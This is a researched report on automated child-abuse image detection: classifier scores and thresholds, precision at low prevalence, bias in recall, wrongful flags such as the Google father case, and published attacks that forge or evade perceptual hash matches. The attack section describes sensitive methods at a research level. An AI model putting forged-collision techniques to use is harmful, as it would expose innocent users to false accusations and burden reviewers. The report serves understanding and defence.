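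Hive's *CSAM Detection* documents a classifier that Hive, a content-moderation company, offers with Thorn, a US non-profit that builds tools against child sexual abuse. Hive computes embeddings of each image or video it receives, then permanently deletes the file so that it doesn't store any CSAM. The classifier works from the embeddings alone. If an image scores 0.97, nobody at Hive can look at it to find out why, so a reviewer has to examine the platform's own copy.

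Hive's classifier returns a score for each of its classes, and the scores sum to 1. Models usually do this by computing a total for each class, raising $e$ to the power of each total, and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Suppose the classes were abuse material, adult pornography and everything else, and an image's totals were 2, 1 and −1. The scores would be about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. Because the scores must sum to 1, raising one lowers the others, so doubt about the age of the person in a pornographic picture shows up as a split between the first two classes. Such a split is useful to a reviewer, because 0.5 for abuse and 0.5 for adult pornography means something very different from 0.5 for abuse and 0.5 for everything else.

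Thorn also recommends its classifier to companies that build AI image generators. They can run it on their training images, pictures that users submit and the generator's output.

A ranking by review priority, such as the one Google's Content Safety API produces, suits a team that can't look at every image. Reviewers with time for 500 images a day start with the highest priority and work down. This in effect creates a cut-off, which rises on busy days without anyone deciding to raise it, so an image that reviewers would have seen on a quiet day may have to wait. Platforms that use a ranking need to check how far down the queue their reviewers get.

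### Models that apply a written policy

These classifiers have their definition of harm built into their weights, so if a platform changes its rules, developers have to relabel images and retrain the classifier. Some newer models instead take the rules as text input when they classify an image.

Google's ShieldGemma 2, released in 2025 with downloadable weights, scores images against written policies. It has about 4 billion weights and builds on Gemma 3, a general model that accepts images and text. The platform supplies an image and a policy, such as one that prohibits graphic violence, and the model computes the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as answers to whether the image violates the policy. The score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the sum of the two. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" has 0.2, the score is 0.75. Google trained the model on three policies, which cover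 sexually explicit, violent and dangerous content.

LlavaGuard, another open model that accepts images, returns a rating, a category and a short written reason. Its developers varied the policies in the training data, so that the same image could break one policy and comply with another. Without examples like these, a model can do well in training while ignoring the policy text.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* describes the same idea applied to text. OpenAI trained that model by rewarding it for consistent judgements under a policy and for explaining them. OpenAI can update a policy faster than it could retrain a classifier, but the reasoning takes more time and computing power. A service with a billion uploads a day probably couldn't run such a model on all of them.

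These models suit terrorist content better than older classifiers do, because a platform can write a policy that allows footage in news reports but not on propaganda channels. They still have only the image and any accompanying text, so a written policy does little to help them detect images shared without consent. General open models are also a poor choice for detecting CSAM, because the public can't lawfully train them on it.

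### From a score to a decision

A score has no effect until the platform sets thresholds for acting on it. OpenAI's documentation for its general moderation model, which covers violence, self-harm and other categories, gives the example of a single frame from a war film with a violence score above 0.8. A site for film fans would allow the frame, while a children's drawing site might block it. OpenAI also returns a yes-or-no flag, but advises developers to use the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic blocking decisions.

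Suppose a platform receives a million images a day, 200 of them harmful. At a threshold of 0.9, its classifier flags 160 of the harmful images and 300 harmless ones. At 0.5, it flags 185 harmful images and 3,000 harmless ones. If reviewers spend 30 seconds on each flagged image, they need just under 4 hours a day at the higher threshold and more than 26 at the lower one. The lower threshold finds 25 more harmful images a day but adds nearly 23 hours of review, most of it spent on harmless images.

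Many platforms would use more than one threshold. The software might hold images scoring above 0.9 for review, publish those between 0.5 and 0.9 but add them to a slower review queue, and take no action on the rest. The action can also depend on how easily the platform can reverse it. For example, OpenAI ran Thorn's classifier on images users uploaded to ChatGPT, which let the company stop the chatbot from describing suspected abuse images. A mistaken refusal annoys a user briefly, but closing an account or reporting its owner to NCMEC can do lasting harm, so a person should look at the image before either step.

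OpenAI requires applicants for its CSAM classifier to have a review process with trained reviewers, a record of each decision and a working connection to NCMEC. Its developer guide also recommends review tools that limit how much material staff are exposed to, and training that covers the limits of automated systems.

A threshold chosen for one version of a model may not suit the next. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading its general moderation model and warns developers that policies built on its scores may need recalibration. After an upgrade, a threshold of 0.9 might flag twice as many images even if users are posting the same kinds of pictures.

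### What a score cannot establish

A score of 0.97 means a 97% chance that the image is harmful only if the developer has adjusted the scores to match real frequencies, on a collection with the same share of harmful images as the platform's uploads. Suppose a model's scores are accurate on a test set in which half the images are harmful. A score of 0.97 then means odds of about 32 to 1 that an image in that set is harmful. On a platform where 1 upload in 10,000 is harmful, the same score means odds of about 32 to 9,999, or a chance of about 0.3%. This calculation assumes that the test set and the platform differ only in their share of harmful images, which is rarely quite true. The score is still useful because an image that receives it is over 30 times as likely as an average upload to be harmful, but it doesn't establish that the image is harmful.

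AiSeek reports that OpenAI has said a score alone can't establish that an image is abuse material and that experts have to review the image. A higher score also doesn't mean the content is more severe. A clear image that the law treats as less serious may score 0.99, while a much worse one that is dark and grainy scores 0.7.

A low score can mislead too. In OpenAI's general moderation model, the category for sexual content involving minors applies only to text, and an image sent without text scores 0 in that category. This 0 means the model made no assessment, so it is not evidence that the image is clean. OpenAI tells developers never to send suspected CSAM to this model, and refers approved organisations to the dedicated classifier.

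With a hash match, an investigator can ask the list-keeper which entry the upload matched, when reviewers approved it and how many of them agreed. The matched image may also have a police file, and sometimes the child's name and date of birth are known. A classifier's score can't be traced to a known image in this way. The model's weights combine small adjustments from every training image, and a developer can't normally tell which images raised a particular score. Keeping the image, the score and the model version at least lets someone repeat the computation later.

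A classifier has no original to compare an image against, which matters most for judging age. Under US law, the question is whether the person was under 18 when the picture was taken, and a model can estimate only how old the person looks. Software and trained reviewers alike may be unable to tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old in a photograph. If police have identified the child in a listed image, a match to that image can settle the question. An image with only a score still requires someone to identify the person.

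## How often each method is wrong

A detector can judge almost every upload correctly and still be wrong about most of the images it flags. Abuse images are so rare on most platforms that even a tiny error rate on harmless uploads can produce more false flags than correct ones.

### The arithmetic of rare images

When abuse images are rare, most of the images a classifier flags can be harmless, even if its false positive rate is low. Suppose a platform receives a million uploads, of which 100 are abuse images. A classifier with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate finds 90 of the abuse images and wrongly flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Reviewers get about 1,090 images, and only about 8% of them show abuse.

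If the false positive rate is instead one in a million, a detector with the same recall flags the same 90 abuse images and about one harmless image, so its precision is 99%. Perceptual hash matching can plausibly reach such a rate, but it finds only images on its list. If 60 of the 100 abuse images are listed, the matcher can find at most 60, however good its hash function is.

In general, if $p$ is the share of uploads that are harmful, $r$ is recall and $f$ is the false positive rate, then

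$$\text{precision}=\frac{p\,r}{p\,r+(1-p)\,f}$$

For rare images, a flag is more likely to be right than wrong only if $f$ is smaller than about $p \times r$. In the example that is 0.009%, about a tenth of the classifier's actual rate. With recall fixed at 90%, precision works out as follows:

| Abuse images per million uploads | False positive rate 0.1% | False positive rate 0.01% | False positive rate 1 in a million |
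|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 47% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 8% | 47% | 99% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 8% | 90% |

Nobody knows which row describes a given platform. As ROOST points out, hotline totals reflect how much companies detect and report, so they can't be used to find out. Thorn's *2025 Impact Report* gives a rough idea of the scale. Thorn's customers processed 415.3 billion files that year and found 5.3 million suspected CSAM files, or about 13 per million. That count includes any harmless files flagged by mistake and leaves out any CSAM the tools missed.

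Even if all 5.3 million flags in Thorn's figures had been wrong, the false positive rate across all the files would have been about 0.0013%, far below the 0.1% in the example. A classifier's own rate could have been higher if customers ran it on only some of the files. Customers may also have kept the rate low by setting strict thresholds, which lets more abuse images through.

A classifier's precision also depends on which images have already been removed. In the example, if the platform first uses hash matching to remove the 60 listed images, only 40 abuse images remain for the classifier to find. It catches 36 of them and still flags about 1,000 harmless images, so its precision drops from 8% to 3.5% although the model is the same. Because a prior hash check can halve a classifier's precision, a published figure is incomplete unless the company states whether one was used.

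### What OpenAI and its partners measured

OpenAI estimated that, on images users had uploaded, its new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool and find roughly the same number of abuse images, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). An image flagged by the new classifier would therefore be about twice as likely to show abuse as one flagged by the existing tool.

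The doubling of precision follows from the 48% drop in flags, so it isn't a separate finding. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images, 200 of them abusive, the new one would flag 520, including the same 200, and precision would rise from 20% to 38%. Precision would also nearly double if it rose from 2% to 4% or from 40% to 77%, but the reviewers' work would be very different in each case. If the new classifier dropped 48% of the flags and lost almost no abuse images, at least about 48% of the older tool's flags were harmless.

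"Roughly the same number" compares two tools, so it leaves out any abuse image that both of them missed. Measuring recall in live traffic is very hard because misses are so rare. In the made-up example, the classifier leaves about 999,000 uploads unflagged, and 10 of them are abuse images. Reviewers would have to look through about 100,000 unflagged pictures, nearly all of them other people's private or ordinary photographs, to expect to find one miss. Developers therefore measure recall on collections that analysts have already labelled, and OpenAI separates this offline evaluation from the online one in its model card.

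One partner, fal, which hosts AI models that generate images and video, tried the classifier before its release and reported that reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as novel CSAM. The other 28% weren't necessarily harmless, since reviewers may have been unable to decide on some. Because the 72% covers only high-confidence flags, precision would probably be worse at a lower threshold.

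invideo AI, which makes a video generator, said that one in four flagged cases led to a ban. This is not quite precision, because a ban is a decision about an account. The company might delete an image and leave the account open, or ban someone partly for other things they had done. SafetyKit, which sells moderation software, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. That is a recall figure for one kind of content. A classifier could reach it by flagging nearly every cartoon, so it means little without the share of harmless cartoons that the classifier also flagged.

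The figures of 72% and one in four don't show that the classifier worked three times as well at fal. Nor can another company predict its own precision from the 72% alone, because precision depends on how common abuse images are among uploads. On a service with 100 abuse images per million uploads, 72% precision at 90% recall would require a false positive rate of about 35 in a million. If 1 upload in 100 were an abuse image, which is conceivable on a badly abused image generator, a false positive rate of 0.35%, a hundred times higher, would give the same precision at the same recall.

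### Why test-set precision doesn't carry over

According to ROOST, OpenAI's model card explains why a classifier's precision on a held-out test set can be very different from its precision on real traffic. The main reason is that the share of abuse images differs. Suppose a developer tests a classifier on 1,000 abuse images and 1,000 harmless ones. It flags 900 of the abuse images and 9 of the harmless ones, so the developer can truthfully advertise 99% precision. The false positive rate is 0.9%. On the platform with 100 abuse images per million uploads, the same classifier would wrongly flag about 9,000 images per million, and its precision would be 1%.

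The harmless images in a test also differ from those on a real site, which can make the site's false positive rate higher or lower than the test's. If a developer fills the harmless half of the test with difficult cases, such as adult pornography and children at the beach, a site where people mostly post cars and furniture will have a lower rate. A swimming club's photo-sharing service could easily have a higher one.

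Live traffic also contains repeated images, which developers remove from a good test set. If a classifier wrongly flags a popular joke picture that 10,000 people post on the same afternoon, it makes 10,000 errors where the test would have counted one, and its precision that day will be very low.

Some of the measured difference in error rates between test sets and live traffic can come from the reviewers who decide what counts as correct. Analysts with a case file may have labeled the test set, while a moderator checking live flags may have a few seconds and no information about the person shown.

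A platform can avoid much of this by running a trial on its own uploads before the classifier affects anyone's account. Reviewers check a random sample of the images it flags, which needn't be huge. If they confirm 50 of 200, the classifier's precision on that platform is probably between 19% and 31%. The trial won't measure recall, for the reason given above.

### Which children a classifier misses

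An overall recall figure can hide large differences between groups of children. Rodriguez and colleagues report that OpenAI's main detection signal, a classifier, flagged about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. It therefore missed about 39% of the images tagged Black and 10% to 16% of those in each other group, so its miss rate was two and a half to four times as high for images tagged Black.

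Even if only 100 of the test images had been tagged Black, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 71%, still well below the other groups, so a small sample alone is unlikely to explain the gap. However, this calculation treats every image as independent, and abuse images often come in series. If most of the images in one group came from a few children, a difficult series or two could lower the group's figure considerably. Rodriguez and colleagues make their concern conditional on the test set being realistic.

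OpenAI is probably not the only company with this problem. Safe Online's *Evaluating AI Tools with Ethics, Fairness, and Purpose in Mind* reports that researchers at REPHRAIN, a British research centre on online privacy and harm, found that existing CSAM detection tools often underperform for victims from underrepresented backgrounds. A platform can't fix this by lowering the threshold for one group, because uploads aren't labelled with the child's race. Lowering it for everyone would catch more of the missed images but also send reviewers more harmless photographs of children from every group.

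ROOST reports that OpenAI's classifier also does worse on images of the youngest children. These misses are especially worrying because a baby can't tell anyone about the abuse, and the image may be the only evidence of it that anyone outside the home ever sees.

Classifiers miss different images depending on their training. A model trained on real abuse material can detect signs that a combination of nudity detection and age estimation overlooks, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*. Examples include images in which the child's face isn't visible, which give an age estimator little information, and images of abuse without explicit nudity. Two products with the same overall recall could therefore miss images of different children.

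### How often unrelated hashes match

Hash matching has a reputation for making almost no mistakes. The European Commission's 2022 impact assessment for its proposed regulation on child sexual abuse repeats an estimate that PhotoDNA produces no more than one false positive in 50 billion. The meaning of this figure depends on what the 50 billion counts. If it counts uploads, a service with a billion uploads a day would see at most one false match every 50 days. If it counts comparisons between two hashes, the same service could see up to about 240,000 false matches a day when checking each upload against NCMEC's 12.1 million hashes. Platforms would hardly have tolerated that many errors for over a decade, so the true rate per upload is presumably much lower, but the estimate alone doesn't show how much lower.

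Apple was clearer about how many images it tested. In its *Security Threat Model Review* of August 2021, it reported comparing about 100 million photographs that weren't CSAM with hashes from NCMEC and getting three false matches. It also checked 500,000 adult pornographic images and got none. Three matches are too few to give a precise rate, but the true rate was probably between 0.6 and 9 per 100 million. Apple was testing its own system, NeuralHash, which counts only identical hashes as a match. PhotoDNA tolerates some differences between hashes, so it probably makes more accidental matches.

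Some pictures are more likely than others to match by accident. Near-blank images are the most obvious danger, although the NeuralHash collision that Ofcom reproduces involves two ordinary photographs. In pHash, for example, a picture of one flat colour contains no stripes or chequers, so all its weights are zero except the one for total brightness. The version that leaves that weight out gives every flat picture the same fingerprint, whatever its colour. In a nearly flat picture, such as a photograph taken by accident inside a coat pocket, faint noise decides many of the bits.

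PDQ's quality score can pick out such images, but it helps only if list-keepers and platforms act on it. (People can also cause false matches deliberately, which is a separate problem from the accidents discussed here.)

Other published figures for hash matching are much worse. According to My Privacy Blog's *Germany's 2024 Report Exposes Chat Control's Fatal Flaw*, LinkedIn reported 75 accounts to EU authorities in the second half of 2021 over files that matched known CSAM, and manual review confirmed CSAM in 31 of the cases. The blog, which opposes the EU's scanning plans, describes this as a false positive rate of nearly 60% for PhotoDNA.

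LinkedIn's 59% is the share of matches that reviewers didn't confirm, while Apple's three in 100 million is the share of harmless photographs that matched. Very few abuse images seem to have turned up on LinkedIn, a network for professional contacts, so even a few wrong matches would be a large share of all matches.

Still, 44 unconfirmed cases is a lot. At Apple's rate, LinkedIn would have had to scan about 1.5 billion pictures in six months to get 44 accidental matches. Some of the cases probably had other causes. PhotoDNA may produce accidental matches more often than Apple's system, or LinkedIn's reviewers may have applied a narrower definition than the people who built the list. Some matches may also have been correct matches to harmless-looking pictures that analysts had listed as part of a series.

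### What the European reports show

The EU's statistics are weaker than its reporting rules might suggest. A 2021 regulation allowed messaging and email providers to scan voluntarily for child abuse material, and required those that did to report each year on what they processed. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2023) was the first review of the scheme. According to the text on EU Monitor, Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and X submitted reports for 2021 and 2022, and relied mostly on PhotoDNA and MD5 for images and videos.

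MD5 is a cryptographic hash, so it makes practically no accidental matches between different files. Combining its results with PhotoDNA's therefore gives a lower error rate than PhotoDNA's own. Suppose 90% of a provider's matches come from MD5 and 10% from PhotoDNA, and reviewers reject 1% of all matches. If all the mistakes are PhotoDNA's, 10% of its matches are wrong.

The regulation required the European Commission to consider, in its second review, whether advances in technology were reducing the "numbers and ratios of errors". The Commission had also tried to make providers' figures easier to compare by setting a standard form for their reports in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2916* (2024).

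The second review, in 2025, still found the "available data are insufficient" to judge whether the scanning was proportionate, according to Patrick Breyer's *Chat control evaluation report*. Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against it, concludes that the Commission has failed to show that the scanning works. That criticism seems fair, but the lack of data doesn't show that the detectors are inaccurate. Supporting his further complaint about significant error rates requires separate figures for each method.

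### Reports that police drop

People often quote police statistics as error rates for scanning. Germany's federal criminal police judged that about 48% of the reports it received through NCMEC in 2024 did not involve a crime under German law. My Privacy Blog calls this an error rate, and mentions false positive rates of up to 80% in Switzerland.

The percentage of dropped reports combines several kinds of failure. Some of these reports may come from a hash collision or a classifier's mistake. Others may concern an image that is illegal in the United States, where the reporting companies are based, but legal in Germany. A report can also begin with a complaint from another user or with a text message, with no image detector involved. Nobody can work out either method's error rate from this percentage. The figure still matters because the police had to open each of those reports, and each one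 exposed somebody's private data to an officer.

In 2024, prosecutors in North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state, dropped about 2,300 referrals without opening an investigation because they judged the reported users innocent, according to Markus Hartmann, head of the state's central cybercrime unit (Wilde, 2026, *One Law, Two Problems*). Criminals had hijacked these users' social media accounts and posted abuse material from them. Better image detection would not prevent this kind of error, because the software had correctly identified the images.

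Thirteen prosecutors do this work in Hartmann's unit. In 2025 they completed about 11,600 investigations against identified suspects and 3,200 against unidentified ones, or more than 1,100 per prosecutor, about five every working day. Someone in the unit has to read each mistaken referral before dropping it.

### The father and the medical photographs

The best-known wrong flag involved a San Francisco father and his toddler son. Kashmir Hill reported the case in the New York Times in August 2022, using only the father's first name, Mark. In February 2021, Mark noticed that his son's penis was swollen and painful, and he took photographs with his Android phone to track it. Because it was a weekend during the pandemic, the family arranged a video consultation, and a nurse asked them to send pictures in advance. Mark's wife used his phone to send some close-ups to her own, then passed them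 on to the doctor, who prescribed antibiotics. The infection soon cleared up.

Mark's phone had also copied the photographs to Google's servers, where Google's software flagged them. The pictures were new, so they couldn't have been on any list, and Hill attributes the flag to the classifier Google had developed to find unknown abuse images. Google disabled Mark's account two days after he took the photographs. He lost his email, his contacts and the pictures of his son's first years. His mobile phone service was also with Google, so he lost his number and couldn't receive the security codes he needed to log in to other accounts.

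Mark asked for a review and explained the infection, but Google refused to restore the account. A person as well as software had checked the pictures, and Google told Hill that its reviewers hadn't seen a rash or redness. It also said it had found a video in the account, from six months before the pictures, of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark didn't remember the video and could no longer open it to check, but thought it was probably an innocent family moment.

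Google had meanwhile reported him, and the San Francisco police obtained warrants for everything in his Google account, including his searches, location history and messages. Mark learned of this only in December 2021, from a police letter. The investigator had concluded that no crime had occurred, but hadn't been able to reach Mark because his phone number and email address no longer worked. Mark sent Google the police report and appealed again. Google didn't change its decision, and told him it would permanently delete the account. He considered suing but decided it wasn't worth the likely cost of about $7,000. Hill also found a father in Houston who had photographed his son for a doctor, lost his account in much the same way, and was also cleared by the police.

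The police would count this as a false positive, but Google, which stood by its decision, apparently wouldn't. A better classifier might not have avoided it, because a parent's close-up for a doctor and an abuser's photograph can look the same. They differ in who took the picture and why, and a classifier that processes only pixels has neither piece of information. A hash matcher would have let Mark's photographs through, since nobody had ever added them to a hash list.

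Many false positives are likely to fall on families. Rashid, May-Chahal and Peersman, in *Weakening end-to-end encryption considered harmful*, expect them to arise mostly on intimate pictures that adults share with each other and on innocent family photographs, such as young children in the bath. A false positive rate averaged over all uploads understates the risk to people who share such pictures. If the average rate is one in 100,000 but all the errors fall on the one upload in 1,000 that shows an undressed child, the rate for those pictures is one in 100.

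More recent cases are harder to trace to a method. In July 2025 the BBC reported on three Instagram users whom Meta had accused of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. Meta told them it had permanently disabled their accounts, then restored the accounts soon after journalists took up their cases. Outsiders can't tell whether a hash match, a classifier or some other system had flagged the accounts.

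### Why there is no independent benchmark

Because possessing CSAM is a crime, there is no public test collection that outsiders could use to compare products. Rashid and colleagues write that the industry's automated tools have never had an independent, public evaluation. They add that most of the tools are commercial and that their makers publish either a narrow evaluation or none, so policymakers have to rely on the developers' claims.

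The claim is a little surprising, because Rashid directs REPHRAIN, Peersman works there, and REPHRAIN's *Evaluation Report* presents the centre's work as the first such evaluation. The explanation seems to be that REPHRAIN examined prototypes, while the claim concerns the tools companies already use.

The British government funded five projects through its Safety Tech Challenge Fund to develop ways of protecting children in end-to-end encrypted messaging, and it asked REPHRAIN to assess them. REPHRAIN first published draft criteria and invited comments. The final criteria cover performance, security, human rights, fairness, explainability and accountability. For each prototype, the evaluators described which measures were present or absent under each criterion, and offered guidance where a tool fell short. These descriptions can reveal, for instance, that a developer never checked for racial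 bias, but they don't include the recall and false positive rates of competing products on the same images, which a buyer would want most.

ROOST has begun research that may come closer. Rebecca Portnoff, its first Scientific Fellow, is leading a study of how accurate CSAM detection tools are. She previously led data science at Thorn, and ROOST's own review tool connects to classifiers from OpenAI and Google, so the study has close ties to the industry it examines. Few people with the necessary experience would lack such ties. In its model card, OpenAI also calls for shared, independent benchmarking. ROOST's staff and their co-writers have described a "tragedy of first movers", in which legal limits and the difficulty of evaluation discourage every developer from publishing before the others do.

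In a workable benchmark, an organisation that can lawfully hold the images would probably keep them, run developers' software on them, and release only the totals. OpenAI trained its classifier on data from NCMEC, so a test built from NCMEC's files might overstate its accuracy. British police images would make a harder and fairer test.

Measuring a very low false positive rate takes far more images than measuring recall. A test with 1,000 independent abuse images would measure a recall of 90% to within about 2 percentage points, but the organisers would need that many for every age group and ethnic group they wanted to compare. Harmless images are lawful to collect, but to show with 95% confidence that a detector's false positive rate is below one in a million, the organisers would have to run it on about 3 million of them without a single false positive.

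Hash matchers would need a further rule, because their recall depends on the proportion of test images already on the list, and the organisers could produce almost any result by choosing that proportion. The organisers would have to report separately how well each matcher finds altered copies of listed images and how much of the material in circulation the list covers. Measuring that coverage requires a representative sample of what offenders share, and no list-keeper has one.

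## Deliberate attacks on hashes and classifiers

People attack image detectors with two opposite aims. In a forced collision, they alter a harmless image until its hash matches one on a hash list. In evasion, they alter a harmful image until it matches nothing on the list or gets a low score from a classifier.

A forced collision hurts the person whose account contains the altered image and the reviewers who have to look at it. It can also hurt people whose lawful pictures a platform removes as a result. Evasion hurts the people shown in the harmful images, because copies that a platform could have blocked keep circulating.

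An attacker trying to evade a hash matcher already has the listed image and only has to change its fingerprint, while an attacker trying to forge a match has to know at least one fingerprint on the list. Both attacks are easier for someone who can run the hash function privately. Researchers call an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the detector, and black-box if the attacker can't see its internals and has to work from its outputs or from other models.

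### Forced collisions, 2020 to 2026

Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer (2020), in *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions*, tested nine 256-bit hashes with white-box access. Three were conventional, including pHash, and six used neural networks. The researchers took pairs of unrelated images and tried to alter one image in each pair so that its hash exactly matched the other's. This worked for 94% to 100% of pairs, depending on the hash, and for 97% with pHash. The altered images weren't always convincing. For the hashes with published scores, they averaged 0.61 to 0.76 on a standard measure of visual similarity, where 1 means identical.

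An attacker can also target the hash list itself. Suppose someone alters a propaganda image so that it has the same hash as a newspaper's logo, then reports it. Reviewers see real propaganda and add its hash to the list, and from then on every upload of the logo matches. Three independent reviews wouldn't prevent this, because the reviewers have judged the image correctly. A list-keeper could catch such an entry by comparing new hashes with those of many popular harmless images before sharing the new ones.

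In August 2021, about two weeks after Apple announced its plan to check photographs with NeuralHash, a developer extracted the NeuralHash network from Apple's software and published a working copy. Within hours, other people had posted forced collisions, which are pairs of quite different pictures with the same hash. Apple told Motherboard, a technology news site, that the published network was a generic version and not the final one meant for iCloud Photos. It added that a second, secret algorithm on its servers would check the matches once an account had 30 of them.

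*Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2021) then measured how often the attack works. The researchers took the network from a Mac and built a stand-in hash list from 20,580 photographs of dogs. With white-box access, they tried to alter 10,000 other photographs to match any entry on that list exactly, and succeeded with 90.81%. The altered photographs averaged 0.96 on the similarity measure, although many had patches of colour, sometimes conspicuous. Counting a match with any of the dogs as a success is a fair test of an attacker who wants to cause false alarms, but an attacker who needed to match one particular entry might succeed less often.

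PhotoDNA and PDQ took longer to break. *Squint Hard Enough*, a 2023 paper by Prokos, Fendley and colleagues, presented forced matches on both. According to Madden and colleagues, its black-box attacks succeeded for 83% of images with PhotoDNA and for all of them with PDQ. The test used only 30 images, and the attacks needed about 2 million queries for PhotoDNA and 600,000 for PDQ. The test also counted two hashes as matching if they differed in fewer than 30% of their bits, or up to 76 of 256 bits for PDQ, which is far too loose for a platform to use.

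In their own black-box test, Madden and colleagues required hashes to agree on more than 90% of their bits, capped queries at about 5,000 and limited how much the image could change. None of their 100 images matched its target on PhotoDNA, PDQ or NeuralHash. The true success rate could still be as high as 3%, but the result suggests that forging a close match is hard for an attacker with limited access. The stricter matching rule is more realistic than a looser one. The query cap is realistic only if the attacker has to go through somebody else's system, and anyone who obtained the PhotoDNA library that leaked in 2021 could run it privately as often as they liked.

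In March 2026, Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel published *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, which gives a mathematical description of a function that produces the same hashes as PhotoDNA on a large set of test images. They used it to alter an image so that it had exactly the same hash as a different one. Their attacks succeeded at rates close or equal to 100% and took seconds or minutes on a personal laptop, whereas earlier attacks took hours on parallel machines and produced only near matches. CyberInsider, a security news site, reported that Microsoft had confirmed that at least some of the attacks affect the version of PhotoDNA now in use.

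### Matches that nobody forged

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, found collisions without altering any images. They treated NeuralHash as a black box and computed hashes for 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces. Twelve collisions involved clearly different pictures, and the first appeared after about 70,000 images. If the 96 bits of a NeuralHash were random and independent, the first collision would take about 280 trillion images. Photographs of faces are so similar that many of the bits usually have the same value or change together. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel estimate that the 96 bits distinguish these photographs only as well as about 31 independent bits would. An equally large set of photographs without people produced no collisions.

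PhotoDNA did somewhat better at a strict match threshold, wrongly matching one pair from the same set of faces, but it wrongly matched 32 pairs at a looser threshold. Earlier researchers had recommended thresholds in this range, saying they produced no false matches. Microsoft hasn't disclosed the threshold it uses.

These results and Apple's three false matches in 100 million photographs can both be right because the tests compared different kinds of images. Apple compared varied photographs with a list of abuse images, while Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel compared similarly framed portraits with one another. Their set contains about 20 billion pairs, so 12 collisions are about one in 1.7 billion pairs. If a hash list contained a million such portraits, roughly one new portrait in 1,700 would match something on it. Real lists and uploads are far more varied, so the rate on a platform should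 be much lower. Their projection that about 5% of 100 million face images would collide with another image in the set therefore does not estimate how many uploads would match a list.

Apple reproduced all of the NeuralHash results and said it was looking for solutions. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel say that the PhotoDNA results hold for the deployed version, and that they have begun discussing the shortcomings with Microsoft. They also traced the much-quoted claim that PhotoDNA makes at most one false match in 50 billion to a 2019 report by Farid, which doesn't explain how he arrived at the number. Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid had set the same error limit for such a tool in 2008, before PhotoDNA existed, so the estimate may be based more on the design goal than on any measurement.

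### What forged matches could do

By 1 December 2026, 594 scientists from 34 countries had signed *Concerns of scientists and researchers Regarding the Proposed Detection Measures* (2026), an open letter against EU proposals to scan private messages. They warn that attackers could use perceptual hashes to generate false accusations against "hundreds of thousands of users". Preneel is one of the letter's press contacts and Leblanc-Albarel signed it, so the letter doesn't independently confirm their research. Defenders of hash matching reply that the lists are secret, that a platform can check a second hash, and that people review the matches.

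Secrecy protects some lists much better than others. NCMEC shares its CSAM hashes with dozens of companies, and an employee of any of them could leak an entry. Struppek and colleagues point out that an attacker could also collect abuse images and compute the hashes directly, and a large enough collection would probably include some that are listed. Collecting such images is a serious crime, which will deter a prankster but not an offender who already has a collection. Terrorist propaganda is often public, so anyone could compute the hash of a notorious image that is almost certainly on a list. Since StopNCII accepts hashes without seeing the pictures, somebody could submit the hash of a rival's publicity photograph without forging anything.

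Checking a second hash is a better defence, at least while nobody outside knows the second function. Apple planned to use one for this reason. An image altered to match an entry's NeuralHash would match the same entry under an unrelated function only by accident. But secrecy can end, as PhotoDNA's did when it leaked in 2021 after about 12 years. An attacker who knows both functions can try to match both, and none of the studies described here measured how much harder that is. A second check also lowers recall. If each function recognises 90% of altered copies and their misses are unrelated, only 81% of copies match under both. Organisations that maintain hash lists also need the original images to compute the second set of hashes, and some no longer have them.

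Human review would expose most forged matches immediately, because a reviewer can see that a picture of a sunset isn't an abuse image and dismiss the match. This protects users only if someone looks at the picture before the platform acts, and Rottier and colleagues found that providers often remove matches without checking them.

Reviewers might not recognise some forgeries. Some lists include harmless-looking pictures from known abuse series, so a moderator who knows this might accept a forged match on an ordinary photograph of a child. Forged matches on pornography showing a young-looking adult are a worse problem, because a reviewer can't reliably tell an 18-year-old from a 17-year-old and would normally take a hash match as strong evidence that the person is a known child. Comparing the upload with the listed original would settle both cases in seconds, but platforms don't have the original.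 NCMEC or the police may have it, so they should make the comparison before anyone treats the match as evidence.

An attacker could also try to overwhelm the reviewers. If each review takes 30 seconds, 100,000 forged images would take one reviewer about 830 hours, or 21 working weeks. If each forgery takes a minute to make, a single laptop could produce them in about ten weeks of continuous running. Laptop time is almost free, and an attacker can use several machines. Platforms can respond by limiting how much new accounts may upload and by dismissing exact copies of a forgery after reviewing it once. The attacker would then need many accounts and many different forgeries.

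Framing a particular person with forged images is possible but doesn't seem like a criminal's obvious choice. Under Apple's plan, the victim would have needed about 30 of them in iCloud before anyone at Apple looked. Hijacking someone's account and posting real abuse material from it is simpler, and such hijackings have led German prosecutors to drop thousands of cases. The studies of forced collisions describe framing as a possibility but don't document a case. Wrongful removal of lawful pictures seems more likely, because no reviewer has a chance to notice the forgery when a platform removes matches automatically.

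Keeping the list secret, checking a second hash and reviewing matches work as safeguards only if the list-keepers and reviewers are honest. Struppek and colleagues describe a government that alters pictures popular with its critics so that the pictures match entries on the list, then spreads them on social media. Each match would identify a probable critic. The government could already know the list and appoint the reviewers, so none of the three safeguards would help.

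### Evasion and the defences against it

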